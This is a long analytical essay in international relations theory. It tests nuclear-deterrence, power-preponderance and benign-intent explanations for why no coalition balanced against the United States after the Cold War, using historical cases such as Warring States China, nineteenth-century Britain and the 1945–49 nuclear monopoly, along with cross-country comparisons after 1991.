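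Fiammenghi puts the first threshold at about a third of the system's military capabilities, a figure he takes from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of how European states responded to strong continental powers. The second threshold would in principle be 50 per cent, where all the other states combined are no stronger than the leader, but he lowers it to about 45 per cent because alliances take effort to run. He thinks the United States is already past the second threshold. Unusually, it avoided the dangerous range between the two thresholds because the Soviet Union roughly matched it for decades and then collapsed.

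These figures are too rough to rely on heavily. The United States accounted for 46 per cent of world military spending in 2006, just above Fiammenghi's second threshold but below the 50 per cent he started from, and American allies accounted for much of the rest. Fiammenghi calls the one-third figure preliminary. The shape of the curve is more useful than the numbers because it shows that a single change in American power can affect both p and g. In the example, a smaller American lead raised g to 0.6 and the benefit of joining to 0.3. If a weaker United States also frightened other states less, so that p fell to 0.02, the benefit would be only 0.12. Fiammenghi still expects a smaller lead to increase balancing, at least until the American share approaches a third.

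American intentions may also depend on American power. Fiammenghi argues that a state in the dangerous stretch can reduce opposition by hiding its ambitions, promoting an attractive ideology, or paying others off, as the United States did when it financed European recovery after 1945. If so, the United States was generous partly to prevent a coalition, and p was low partly because others might have balanced against it. He expects these payments to shrink once the leader is too strong for others to resist. Rivals who expect this too have less reason to accept the payments.

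Fiammenghi also uses more than one explanation, citing American preponderance for some states and benign intent for others. He thinks China and Russia lack the means to challenge the United States even if they dislike its primacy. European governments, he says, have not balanced mainly because they do not regard the United States as a threat and are happy to let it pay for part of their defence, rather than because of American power.

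Nuclear weapons also affect more than one term, because they should both reduce the danger of attack and make American intentions matter less to a state that has them. When d is 0.9, an increase in p from 0.05 to 0.5 adds 0.45 to the benefit of joining a coalition. For a state with no nuclear force, the same increase adds 4.5. If d were 1, a coalition would bring no benefit even if the United States were certain to be hostile.

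But Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, argues that it is senseless for states to pool their forces against a country that could destroy them all anyway. On this view, American nuclear weapons reduce g independently of the American lead in conventional forces. He adds that a nuclear state that builds up its conventional forces may look aggressive and provoke a preventive attack, which would raise c. Removing nuclear weapons would then change several terms at once. With d at 0 and the other starting values unchanged, the benefit of joining exceeds the cost once g exceeds 0.2. If removing nuclear weapons also raised g that far, they would have been necessary. The claim that no single cause was necessary therefore holds only if the three causes are reasonably separate.

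Against Monteiro, Layne objects that nuclear weapons should protect a state however the United States behaves, which implies that d stays the same when p rises. Monteiro's reply implies that d falls if the United States puts pressure on a rival's region or economy.

Monteiro adds that the way the United States gained its lead may have mattered. It became the unipole because its competitor collapsed. He argues that if it had set out to dominate the world, other states, including those with nuclear weapons, would probably have balanced against it early on, because an open bid for primacy signals aggressive intent. Jervis calls this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis. The accidental origin of American primacy is therefore another possible reason no coalition formed, and like the others, it was present from the start.

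### Observations that could separate the explanations

Fiammenghi complains that realism as a whole can never be proven wrong. If states balance against a strong power, they confirm balance-of-power theory, and if they do not, they confirm the rival realist theory that preponderance is stable. Monteiro made a similar complaint in his reply in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues. Declinists, who thought American primacy was ending, pointed to China's economic growth, while primacists, who thought it would last, pointed to American military strength. Both were right about the facts, but Monteiro said their arguments were so far "empirically equivalent" because neither side had specified its theory well enough. The nuclear, preponderance and benign-intent explanations, which he was not discussing, can have the same problem if their supporters do not say in advance what would count against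 them.

China's military build-up shows how this happens. Monteiro says that Layne and Beckley both infer from it that China will go on to build forces capable of fighting in other regions, as past great powers did. He objects that they assume nuclear weapons did not change great-power politics, which is the point in dispute. That is a fair criticism, but it applies to him as well. He expects the build-up to stop at the edge of East Asia, but his critics would also expect it to stay within that limit for some years before China built forces for other regions.

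An observation can help to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under another. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the three explanations are equally likely to be the main reason no coalition formed, and that each would have made that outcome 90 per cent likely. Learning that no coalition formed leaves each explanation at one third. Now suppose she learns a fact that had an 80 per cent chance of occurring under the first explanation but only 40 per cent under each of the others. The first rises to one half and the others fall to a quarter each. This second fact is a discriminating observation, meaning one that is clearly more likely under one explanation than under another. As long as the three causes remain in place, another year without a coalition is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it does not help to choose between them.

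The three explanations lead to different expectations in at least four situations.

| Situation | Nuclear explanation | Preponderance explanation | Benign-intent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state has no nuclear weapons | It seeks allies or a bomb of its own more eagerly than nuclear states do | It balances no more than nuclear states do, and less if it is weaker | Its behaviour depends on its relations with Washington |
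| The power gap narrows | States with secure forces still need no coalition | Balancing increases as success becomes more likely | Little changes unless opinions of American aims also change |
| The United States behaves aggressively | In the strict version, secure nuclear states change little. In Monteiro's version, they arm if the pressure falls on their region or economy | States protest but form no coalition while the lead lasts | Balancing increases, most of all among states that think they could be next |
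| The United States threatens second-strike forces | Rivals quickly rebuild their protection, and look for allies if they cannot | Rivals do only what they can afford, and the threat gives them no special hope of success | The reaction depends on whether rivals expect the United States to use its advantage |

Threats to second-strike forces bear most directly on the nuclear explanation. If American missile defences or more accurate missiles endangered China's deterrent, they would reduce the protection that supposedly made allies unnecessary, without making the United States any easier to defeat. A strong Chinese reaction would therefore suggest that China relied on its nuclear force, but it would not show that a coalition would have formed without that force. A government that restored its deterrent by building more missiles would again have no need of allies. A distrustful government might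 also react strongly because it saw the new weapons as evidence of hostile plans, as a supporter of the benign-intent explanation would expect.

A narrowing power gap is the best test of the preponderance explanation, because only that explanation requires states to behave differently as the gap narrows. Fiammenghi predicts such a change, writing that power politics, "frozen" by American primacy, will probably heat up as soon as the American advantage begins to erode. But the result of the test depends on which gap is measured. By 2015 China had gained on the United States much faster in economic output than in the ability to fight far from home. If economic output is the right measure, balancing should already have increased by then. If global military reach is the right measure, it need not have. Choosing the measure after seeing what China did would allow the explanation to fit either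 result.

Other states' reactions to American aggression distinguish the benign-intent explanation from the preponderance explanation quite well, but they distinguish benign intent from Monteiro's theory only when the United States fights outside its rivals' regions. Monteiro holds that American aggression in the Middle East after 2001 gave no state reason to balance, because no country in that region had an economy large enough to make it a great power. But if states respond to how threatening the United States appears, the invasion of Iraq could have alarmed the Chinese and Russian governments even though it took place far from both countries. An increase in Chinese or Russian arming in response to a distant American war would therefore favour the benign-intent explanation over Monteiro's theory.

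A fair comparison with states that lacked nuclear weapons is hard to find. Germany and Japan are the obvious candidates, but they were American allies and depended on nuclear protection that could hardly work against the United States itself. If only a state's own nuclear force made allies unnecessary, Germany and Japan should have been more anxious about American power than China or Russia were. If they were not, this would show that something else can also keep a rich country from balancing, but it would not explain why China and Russia did not form an alliance.

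Monteiro's way of classifying states makes this evidence harder to use. He counts as a minor power any country that would lose an all-out defensive war against the strongest state, and in practice he treats nuclear weapons as the dividing line. Japan, with the world's third-largest economy, is therefore a minor power like the tiny island nation of Nauru, while North Korea is a major power like China. In the roundtable, Jeffrey Taliaferro of Tufts University questioned whether Germany and Japan should count as minor powers. Monteiro defended the division as the simplest one that served his purpose. He argues that minor powers at odds with the United States have no great power to turn to, so some will seek nuclear weapons. But he concedes to Taliaferro that his book does not fully explain which minor powers will defy the United States and which will comply. Without that explanation, his theory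 is consistent with both a compliant Japan and a defiant Iraq, so neither case tests it much.

Monteiro concedes that a state determined to change the status quo would arm anyway, which creates a similar problem. If a researcher's only evidence that China is such a state is that it has armed, the theory fits whatever China does.

### Studying a case that cannot be repeated

In a 2012 article responding to Jervis's book *System Effects* (1997), Monteiro defended asking questions that have only one case and several causes that are hard to separate. Some political scientists would say such questions are not worth asking. He describes a profession that had come to rank research by how cleanly it isolates a cause. Experiments rank first, because the researcher assigns the treatment at random, followed by statistical studies of many cases and then close studies of rare events. Researchers cannot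 assign nuclear weapons to great powers at random, and there have been far too few unipoles for statistics. In Monteiro's view, scholars were therefore neglecting some of the most important subjects in their field.

He also argues that a perfect experiment would miss part of what matters. An experimenter tries to change one thing and hold everything else constant, but in a system, changing one part alters the others. Removing nuclear weapons while keeping alliances and intentions the same would create a world that could never exist. Strict standards would also rule out the existing research on nuclear deterrence, which rests on a handful of crises and no nuclear exchange, and he thinks people would not be better off without it. He proposes that scholars study important questions with the best method each one allows, while making more modest claims about what they can predict.

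This is a good reason to study why no coalition formed, but it does not make the evidence stronger. A researcher with only one unipole to study still needs facts that are more likely under one explanation than under another. The modesty Monteiro recommends applies to his own theory of unipolarity as much as to competing theories.

One of Jervis's examples shows that a prediction can fail because people believe the theory behind it. According to domino theory, a government that gives way on one issue will look weak and face demands on others. Leaders who believe this act firmly after a concession, so the further demands never come and the theory looks false. Similarly, if American officials believed balance-of-power theory's warning that reckless use of their power would unite other states against them, they had a reason to be careful, and their care could have helped prevent the coalition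 that theorists expected. The lack of a coalition would then be partly a result of officials' belief in the theory, and would be weaker evidence against it.

No one can rerun the years after 1991 with one cause removed, but researchers can compare them with places and periods in which one of the causes was absent. Before 1945, for example, no state had a nuclear force. If coalitions regularly failed to form against leading states then too, nuclear weapons are less likely to be what prevented one after the Cold War.

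## Evidence from leading states before mutual nuclear deterrence

If Monteiro is right that a unipolar world could not last long without nuclear weapons, leading states before 1945 should nearly always have met effective opposition. They often did in Europe but often did not elsewhere, and even European states treated the leading naval power quite differently from the leading land power.

### Empires that nobody stopped

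Balance-of-power theorists took almost all their evidence from modern Europe. The eight case studies in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) instead cover the Assyrian Empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, two aspects of Rome's rise, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

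The editors counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check a power that might come to dominate the whole system. A king who joined the strongest empire against a local enemy was counted as helping the empire, whatever his reasons. Internal balancing included copying the empire's weapons or its methods of government. The editors classed a system as hierarchical once one state dominated most of it. They did not require control of the whole system, since even Rome had the Parthian Empire and the German tribes on its borders.

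In these cases one state came to dominate "over and over again", so power did not stay divided among several states as balance-of-power theorists expect. The editors then asked, as a separate question, whether states had at least tried to prevent this and been overwhelmed by something the theory leaves out. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) drew on the same research in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and concluded that it contradicts any theory in which international systems tend towards balance.

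Several of the causes that Kaufman and his co-editors consider have nothing to do with weapons. One is free-riding, in which states far from the danger leave the fighting to those nearby. Governments also often cannot tell which of several ambitious neighbours is the real threat, and they may clear the way for a new empire by weakening an old one. A rising power can exploit both problems by offering some opponents land or favours to stay out. Reform at home is difficult too, because it usually takes something from nobles or officials who can block it. An empire with good administrators can turn each conquest into more soldiers and taxes, which makes the next conquest easier.

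China in the Warring States period illustrates most of these problems. In the fourth century BCE seven large kingdoms were competing for territory. Qin, in the west, was not the strongest at first, but its rulers began to award rank for success in battle, tax and conscript peasants directly, and govern conquered land through appointed officials. The other kingdoms saw the danger and formed alliances against Qin several times. In 318 BCE five of them attacked it together and failed. But they also wanted one another's land. In 284 BCE Qin took part in a joint war that ruined Qi, the eastern kingdom best placed to resist Qin. Qin bribed ministers at rival courts and attacked its neighbours while others stood aside. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six remaining kingdoms. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, emphasises these divide-and-conquer tactics and the reforms that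 strengthened Qin at home.

Qin's rivals had strong reasons to unite and lost their independence because they did not. A missing or ineffective coalition is therefore poor evidence that governments feel safe, which is a warning for supporters of both the nuclear and the benign-intent explanations. The case only partly supports the preponderance explanation. The other six kingdoms together were stronger than Qin for much of the period, so they could have succeeded, but they could not cooperate for long enough. Their failure supports Wohlforth's argument about free-riding more than his argument about the size of the leader's advantage.

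The parallel with 1991 is also loose. The Chinese kingdoms formed coalitions that fell apart, whereas Russia and China never formed one after the Cold War. The obstacles that break up an alliance may differ from those that stop governments from proposing one.

Wohlforth's project examined whether states tried to balance as well as whether they succeeded, so the theory could have found support in their efforts even where balancing failed. This suggests that the project was not designed to reject the theory, although Wohlforth was already known for arguing that American primacy would last. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises its author's review of four books on the subject, also concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot be reconciled with the evidence. The reviewer thought a weaker version might be defensible, but only if it separated the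 pressures Waltz described from the results he predicted.

### Leading armies and leading navies

Modern Europe remains the best evidence that strong states provoke coalitions. No state in the last five centuries has conquered the continent and kept it. Levy (2022) treats this as a puzzle because other continental systems, including Warring States China, came under one ruler. Studies he published with William Thompson in 2005 and 2010 found that Europeans generally balanced against states that threatened to dominate the continent but not against the leading sea power.

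The second study, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), compared great-power alliances within Europe with those in the wider maritime system over the same five centuries. Great powers often formed coalitions against a state that might dominate Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more concentrated naval power was, the rarer and smaller the coalitions against the leading sea power were. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger numbers, than they allied against it.

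Strength on land did not automatically provoke a coalition either. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that great powers balanced systematically against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. This fits the threshold of about a third of military capabilities that Fiammenghi took from their work. A German prince in 1700 could tolerate France as the strongest state in Europe, but he had more reason to join a coalition against it if it looked able to conquer the rest.

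Levy and Thompson explain the difference between leading land and sea powers by their aims. A land power grows by taking territory from its neighbours, who are often great powers too. A sea power is more interested in access to markets, and it does not need to conquer France or Russia to trade with them. A fleet is also poorly suited to occupying a capital. It can ruin a country's trade and seize its colonies, but these losses are easier to survive than an invasion.

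There are two possible explanations for the finding that stronger naval leaders faced fewer coalitions. Other states may have given up on resisting because the leader was too far ahead, as the threshold argument of Brooks and Wohlforth implies. Or they may not have minded much, because a navy did not endanger their territory. The alliances with the leader slightly favour the second explanation, since a state that had only given up on resisting would not necessarily help the leader. But weak states also join strong ones to share the gains, so the alliances do not settle the question.

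Britain after 1815 is the nearest earlier parallel to the United States. It had by far the largest navy, the most industrialised economy and a growing empire, yet the continental powers formed no lasting alliance to end its lead at sea. In 1854 France joined Britain in a war against Russia, which had the largest army in Europe. Britain's war against the Boer republics in southern Africa, which began in 1899, made it widely hated on the continent, but despite talk of a league against it, none formed. France and Russia did become allies in the 1890s, and their combined fleets worried the British, but the military terms of their alliance dealt with an attack by Germany or its partners.

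Leading sea powers could also provoke coalitions, as Britain did when France, Spain and the Netherlands fought it during the American War of Independence. After 1815, individual rivals kept building ships. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship in 1859, and Germany started a large battle fleet at the end of the century. Nineteenth-century Europeans thus balanced against Britain mainly by building up their own forces, if they balanced at all. The United States later faced a similar combination of growing navies and no opposing alliance.

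Britain was never a unipole in the sense used for the United States. Its army was too small to fight France or Russia on land without allies. Monteiro points out in his exchange with Wohlforth and colleagues that when European states were dividing up Africa, Britain, France and Germany each had to consider the others' interests, because all three could send forces there. He contrasts this with the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, when American officials did not have to worry about a Chinese military response.

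The United States also looks less like a pure sea power to Russia or China than Britain did to France. After 1991 it kept soldiers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and in 2003 it occupied Iraq with a large army. But the German, Japanese and South Korean governments wanted the troops there, and the oceans still made it hard for the United States to annex any part of Russia or China.

### A cause older than nuclear weapons

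The naval evidence introduces another cause, the leader's distance by sea, which operated long before the Cold War. In the condition for joining a coalition set out earlier, distance mainly reduces p, the chance that the leader will attack a vital interest. It may also raise c, the cost of joining, because rivals need expensive fleets to reach the leader. The nuclear term d was zero for every state before 1945. In the earlier example, removing the nuclear force did not by itself produce a coalition, a case that resembles Britain in 1850. A coalition did form when the leader was also made more threatening, as Napoleon was.

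The historical record therefore refutes the claim that only nuclear weapons can prevent a coalition. It also weakens Monteiro's belief that an unbalanced system could not last long without nuclear weapons. He can reply that Britain lacked the global military lead of the United States, and that the ancient empires with such a lead in their own regions were conquering their rivals rather than coexisting with them. This reply is reasonable for Britain but less convincing for the ancient empires, because balance-of-power theorists expect threatened states to prevent such conquests.

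Nuclear weapons could still have been important after 1991. Suppose that American troops abroad made the United States more threatening than nineteenth-century Britain, so that p was 0.2 while the other starting values stayed the same. Without nuclear weapons, the benefit of joining would be 2, which is twice the cost and enough to produce a coalition. With d at 0.9, the benefit would be only 0.2. Distance could then explain why Britain faced no coalition, while nuclear weapons explained why the United States faced none. Cases without nuclear weapons can show that something else is sometimes enough to prevent a coalition, but not that it was enough for Russia and China.

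It is uncertain how much protection water gives. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The Aegean and the narrow strait between Asia and Europe hindered the Persians when they invaded Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean to move troops and supplies. The sea's effect depended on whether a state had the ships and organisation to use it. The American military was unusually good at using the sea, so the oceans may have reassured other governments less than they would have in 1850. Russian and Chinese leaders also had to consider missiles and bombers, which an ocean does little to stop.

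### Poorer states that challenged richer ones

Earlier history also counts against the preponderance explanation, which holds that a wide power gap stops states from challenging the leader. Monteiro compares China with earlier states that mounted major military challenges despite being further behind, and concludes that the gap cannot be what held China back. In his reply to Layne and Beckley, he cites the Soviet Union, which competed with the United States around the world from a weaker economic position than China's.

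The approximate ratios support his argument. Most Western estimates put the Soviet economy at between a third and a little over half the size of the American one. In 2014 China's was about 60 per cent as large at market exchange rates. Layne cites the International Monetary Fund's announcement that year that China's economy had overtaken the American one when adjusted for lower Chinese prices. Japan took a greater risk in 1941, when it attacked the United States with an economy roughly a fifth as large. Germany's naval challenge to Britain before 1914 is a poor example, because the German economy had caught up by then.

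Lind (2024) studied how much power a state needs to count as a great power and reached a compatible conclusion. Great powers have often entered into dangerous competition with the leading state despite being far weaker.

A serious objection to these comparisons is that they include only challengers and leave out every state that considered the odds and decided not to try. Japan's attack proves that a government can challenge a country five times as rich, so Monteiro's comparison is effective against the claim that such a gap makes a challenge impossible. It is weaker evidence on whether the gap makes a challenge unlikely. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know how often states at each level of relative wealth challenged the leader, counting those that never did.

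The preponderance explanation could be right about the 1990s even if it is wrong about the years when Monteiro was writing. In 1991 the Chinese economy was far smaller than it became by 2014, and the Russian economy was collapsing.

Supporters of the preponderance explanation can also question the measure, since they have always said that the size of an economy is a bad guide to power. Monteiro partly agrees with them. According to Layne, Monteiro treats income per person as the main indicator of whether a country can develop advanced weapons, and therefore expects China to have trouble matching the American military. But that difficulty might explain why China did not try. Layne prefers total output, and says that almost all scholars who study rising powers do too. Monteiro's argument against the preponderance explanation is stronger on Layne's measure, although Layne disagrees with most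 of the conclusions Monteiro draws from it.

The earlier challengers also started from stronger military positions than China did after the Cold War. The Soviet Union came out of the Second World War with a huge army already in the middle of Europe, so it could compete on land without first building up its forces. Japan in 1941 had a fleet that was briefly a match for the American one in the Pacific. China had neither advantage. Its economic position was better than theirs, but it would have needed much longer to turn wealth into forces that could fight the United States far from home.

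Japan had a particular reason to gamble on war, because the United States had cut off its oil while it was trying to conquer China. Japanese leaders thought they would grow weaker if they waited. China after 1991, by contrast, was growing richer through trade with the United States and could expect to be stronger in ten years. That difference fits Monteiro's emphasis on whether the leading state lets its rivals' economies grow. It also fits the benign-intent explanation, since Japanese leaders had good reason to think American policy threatened interests they considered vital.

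### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Between August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, only the United States had the bomb. Layne calls these years America's "first unipolar moment". He cites the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who wrote that American factories produced more than half the world's output and that the United States held about half the world's monetary reserves. Layne adds that only the United States could send air and naval forces over long distances. Yet he writes that the Soviet Union "competed hard" to balance American power. He takes this as evidence that a weaker state will compete with a dominant one even when the odds are terrible, and that nuclear weapons do not stop it.

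Monteiro answers that a period when only one side had nuclear weapons cannot count against a theory about what happens when both sides have them. He is plainly right. The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent then, so the nuclear explanation predicts that it would arm, look for allies and try to build a bomb quickly, and it did all three.

Monteiro also denies that the world was unipolar. After the war the United States sent most of its soldiers home, and he argues that the balance of conventional forces then favoured the Soviet Union in most regions outside the Western Hemisphere. He quotes the Harmon Committee, an American military panel, which found in May 1949 that an American attack on the Soviet Union would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. He considers a state that could do this a great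 power, despite its much smaller economy.

Layne thinks the Soviet Union had no real ability to fight overseas until after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If lacking that ability disqualifies China from being a great power today, he argues, it should also have disqualified the Soviet Union in the 1950s, a decade almost everyone regards as bipolar. The two men are partly talking about different things. Soviet troops could reach Paris or Tehran by land, but they could not have fought a war in Latin America. If a great power must be able to sustain force in every region, Layne has a good case that only the United States qualified in the late 1940s, although even American forces were thinly spread by then.

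The definition of unipolarity matters for the preponderance explanation. If the late 1940s were unipolar, they are a second case, in which the main rival balanced at once against a leader with half the world's industry and the only nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth would find this hard to explain by economic measures. They could plausibly answer, using Monteiro's evidence, that Soviet strength on land kept the gap narrow in Europe, where it mattered most. But that would mean a large lead in wealth, technology and naval power does not discourage a rival that has a strong enough army nearby.

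In February 1950, soon after the American nuclear monopoly ended, the Soviet Union and China signed a mutual defence treaty against Japan and any state allied with it, by which they meant the United States. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb but could not yet count on retaliating against American cities after a surprise attack, and China had no nuclear weapons. The timing therefore fits the nuclear explanation. But the treaty fits the benign-intent explanation equally well, because the two governments shared an ideology and both regarded the United States as hostile. It also does not contradict the preponderance explanation, because Soviet forces were strong on land.

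Soviet behaviour after the country became safer is harder to explain by nuclear deterrence. If the Soviet Union had armed mainly because it lacked a deterrent, its conventional competition with the United States should have eased once it had secure nuclear forces. Layne points out that after the Cuban crisis it expanded both its nuclear arsenal and its ability to fight overseas. Monteiro's two conditions can account for this, as they can for the rest of the superpowers' rivalry. But under that explanation, China after 1991 behaved differently from the Soviet Union in the 1970s because of American conduct, not because it possessed a deterrent.

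## Evidence from comparing countries after 1991

No state had a nuclear force before 1945, so earlier history cannot show how having one changes a state's behaviour. After 1991 all other states faced the United States as the only superpower, but only some of them had nuclear forces. Some were American allies, while others had good reason to fear an American attack. They also differed in how much they could have added to a coalition against the United States. If one of the three causes mattered most, states that lacked it should have behaved differently from the rest.

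### Eleven countries

In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), T. V. Paul of McGill University listed seven countries that he thought had the actual or potential means to balance against the United States: Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Russia. He found no military alliance against it among them. The table compares six of these countries with five weaker ones that clashed with Washington. It stops in 2017 because American policy towards Iran and North Korea changed sharply the next year.

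| Country | Own nuclear force | Economy | Relations with Washington | Response to American power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Large and secure | Collapsed in the 1990s, then recovered | Cooperative at first, later hostile | Protests and later rearmament, no alliance |
| China | Small, security uncertain | Poor in 1991, second largest by 2010 | Mixed | Arms build-up near its coast, no alliance |
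| France | Small and secure | Rich | Ally | Diplomatic opposition at times |
| India | Tested weapons in 1998, could not reach the United States | Poor but growing | Cool, then friendly | None |
| Germany | None | Rich | Ally | Diplomatic opposition at times |
| Japan | None | Rich | Ally | Closer alliance with Washington |
| Iraq | None, programme stopped after 1991 | Small, under sanctions | Hostile until 2003 | Looked to France and Russia for help |
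| Iran | None, active programme | Medium | Hostile | Expanded its programme, accepted limits in 2015 |
| Libya | None, programme until 2003 | Small, oil-rich | Hostile until 2003 | Gave up its programme |
| Serbia | None, no known weapons programme | Small | Hostile until 2000 | Looked to Russia for help |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Very poor | Hostile | Built nuclear weapons |

A serious coalition would have needed Russia or China. All three causes applied to both, so we can learn little about why they did not form one by comparing them with other countries. Changes in their behaviour over time are better evidence.

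All three explanations also fit France, which had missile submarines, a much smaller economy than the United States and a place in NATO. India is a little more informative. It was not an American ally, it lost its main foreign supporter when the Soviet Union dissolved, and the United States imposed sanctions on it after its nuclear tests. Its missiles could not reach American territory. India still sought no alliance against the United States, and in 2008 the two governments signed a civilian nuclear trade agreement. The simplest reason is that Indian leaders worried far more about Pakistan and China than about the United States, which fits the benign-intent explanation. A supporter of the nuclear explanation could answer that India's ability to hit American ships and bases in the region was enough protection.

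France and Germany make a closer comparison. They were rich neighbours in the same alliance, but only France had nuclear weapons. If a state's own nuclear force was what kept it from balancing, Germany should have been keener than France to find partners against the United States. It was no keener, and French governments were, if anything, the more difficult allies.

Suppose that France and Germany both put the chance of an American attack, p, at only 0.005, and that the other starting values in the condition for joining a coalition set out earlier stay the same. The benefit of joining would be 0.05 for Germany and, because of its nuclear weapons, only 0.005 for France. Both values are far below the cost of 1, so neither country would join. The two cases therefore show that a country that trusts the United States does not need nuclear weapons to stay out of a coalition, but they do not show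 what a less trusting country would do.

### Rich countries without the bomb

Germany and Japan are hard to reconcile with the view that nuclear weapons explain the whole outcome, because neither country has them. Paul gives three reasons why the second-rank powers did not fear conquest. The first is that they possessed nuclear weapons, which is not true of these two of the seven countries on his list. The second is that the United States avoided direct involvement in secessionist movements in China, India and Russia, which does not apply to Germany or Japan either. The third is that nationalist resistance makes it impractical to occupy a foreign country permanently. This could apply to both, but an invader can overthrow a government even if it cannot hold the country, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

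Germany and Japan could not retaliate against an American attack and had American troops on their soil, but their governments did not show the anxiety that the strict nuclear explanation predicts. In the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification, Germany renounced nuclear weapons and accepted a limit of 370,000 troops, and it later cut its forces well below that. In 1997 Japan and the United States agreed on new guidelines that gave Japanese forces a larger supporting role in a regional crisis.

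The preponderance explanation correctly predicts that neither country would lead a coalition, but it has more trouble explaining why neither tried to protect itself more cheaply. A small nuclear force can deter an attack by a much stronger state and costs far less than a rival navy. According to the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* (2020), Japan could have had a working nuclear force very quickly. North Korea built one with a tiny fraction of Japan's wealth. The American lead over North Korea was much larger than the lead over Japan, so the size of the lead cannot explain why the poorer country built the bomb. Relations with Washington can explain it, because North Korea expected hostility from the United States, while Japan expected protection.

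This comparison is strong evidence that expectations of American behaviour mattered, though other differences complicate it. Japan had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, American officials would have objected strongly, and most Japanese voters opposed a bomb after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These obstacles might have stopped even a moderately worried government, but probably not one that seriously expected an American attack.

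### The American nuclear umbrella

A defender of the nuclear explanation can answer that Germany and Japan did have nuclear protection under the American promise known as the nuclear umbrella. This helps explain why Japan did not build a bomb to deter China or North Korea. But the umbrella could not protect Japan from the United States itself, so Japan's d in the condition for joining a coalition was still zero.

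Japanese leaders relied partly on the American nuclear umbrella for their country's survival. They would probably not have done so if they had expected the United States to become an enemy. Japan's reliance on the umbrella is therefore better evidence for the explanation based on benign American intent than for the one based on nuclear deterrence.

American protection may also have raised c, the cost of joining a hostile coalition, because an ally that joined would lose that protection against everybody else. The Cato Institute chapter summarises a related argument by Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth, who claim that American commitments make allies more secure and less inclined to arm in ways that alarm their neighbours, and that allies' dependence gives Washington leverage over their policies. If they are right, nuclear weapons helped to prevent a coalition even among states without them,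 by making those states dependent on the United States rather than safe from it.

This version applies only to an ally that fears some third country. Germany should have felt freer to defy Washington than Japan did, because the Soviet army had left Germany while North Korea was building missiles that could reach Tokyo. Consistent with this, Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, while Japan supported it and sent about 600 soldiers in 2004 to help with reconstruction. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one war and two countries, and Schröder had domestic reasons for his position. Even with its greater freedom, Germany opposed the United States only diplomatically and did not look for military partners.

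Monteiro avoids the difficulty by predicting when nuclear-armed states will stay passive, without claiming that every state without nuclear weapons will resist. Germany and Japan therefore do not refute his theory. But if they stayed out of a coalition for some other reason, nuclear weapons explain at most part of the outcome, and that other reason may have been enough to keep Russia and China out as well.

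### Weak states that expected an attack

Iraq, Iran, Libya, Serbia and North Korea were not friends of the United States and, at first, had no nuclear weapons. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), built much of his theory around states like these, which he calls recalcitrant minor powers. Such a state cannot be sure what the United States intends. During the Cold War it could ask the Soviet Union for protection, but after 1991 no rival superpower remained. Nuclear-armed countries such as Russia and China were already safe, so they had little reason to take risks for a weak state, and they could not send large forces far from home in any case. Monteiro calls this position "extreme self-help" and expects a state in it to strengthen its army, prepare for guerrilla war and, above all, try to build nuclear weapons.

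The United States has reasons to stop a weak, hostile state from building nuclear weapons. Once the state has them, Washington can no longer easily coerce or overthrow its government, and the state's neighbours may start to arm as well. The state is still vulnerable while it is building the weapons, which makes this the most tempting time to attack. Neither the state's promise never to build a bomb nor an American promise never to invade would be believable.

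Iraqi leaders noticed the lack of a protector almost at once. The Soviet Union still existed during the 1991 Gulf War, but it had stopped competing with the United States in the Middle East. Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, complained afterwards that the war would not have happened "if we still had the Soviets as our patron". According to Monteiro, Saddam Hussein expected France or Russia to prevent an invasion in 2003, and thought his army could otherwise make the war unacceptable to American voters. China, France and Russia refused to support the invasion at the United Nations, but none did much to stop it.

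Serbia had a similar experience in 1999, when NATO bombed it over Kosovo. Its leaders hoped Russia would make NATO stop. Russian leaders had their own reason to help, since Paul reports that they saw parallels between Kosovo and the Muslim separatists they were fighting in Chechnya. But on 6 May Russia agreed on a peace plan with the leading Western powers, and within weeks it was pressing Serbia to accept.

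The other three countries had nuclear programmes. North Korea's dated from the 1960s, and through the 1990s its government avoided any open move to build a weapon. About two weeks after Baghdad fell in April 2003, its officials told the Americans that North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Iran's programme began in the 1950s, under a government friendly to the United States. Monteiro attributes the programme's revival after 1989 to a new supreme leader who favoured nuclear weapons, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and, above all, the larger American presence in the region. Libya agreed to give up its programme in December 2003. In 2011 Russia and China abstained when the Security Council voted to authorise force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO aircraft then helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

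North Korea was less alone than Monteiro suggests. Its defence treaty with the Soviet Union lapsed in 1996, but a 1961 treaty still committed China to come to its aid. North Korea's leaders evidently did not trust that promise enough to do without a bomb. But they kept the treaty after their first nuclear test, so they still saw some value in having an ally.

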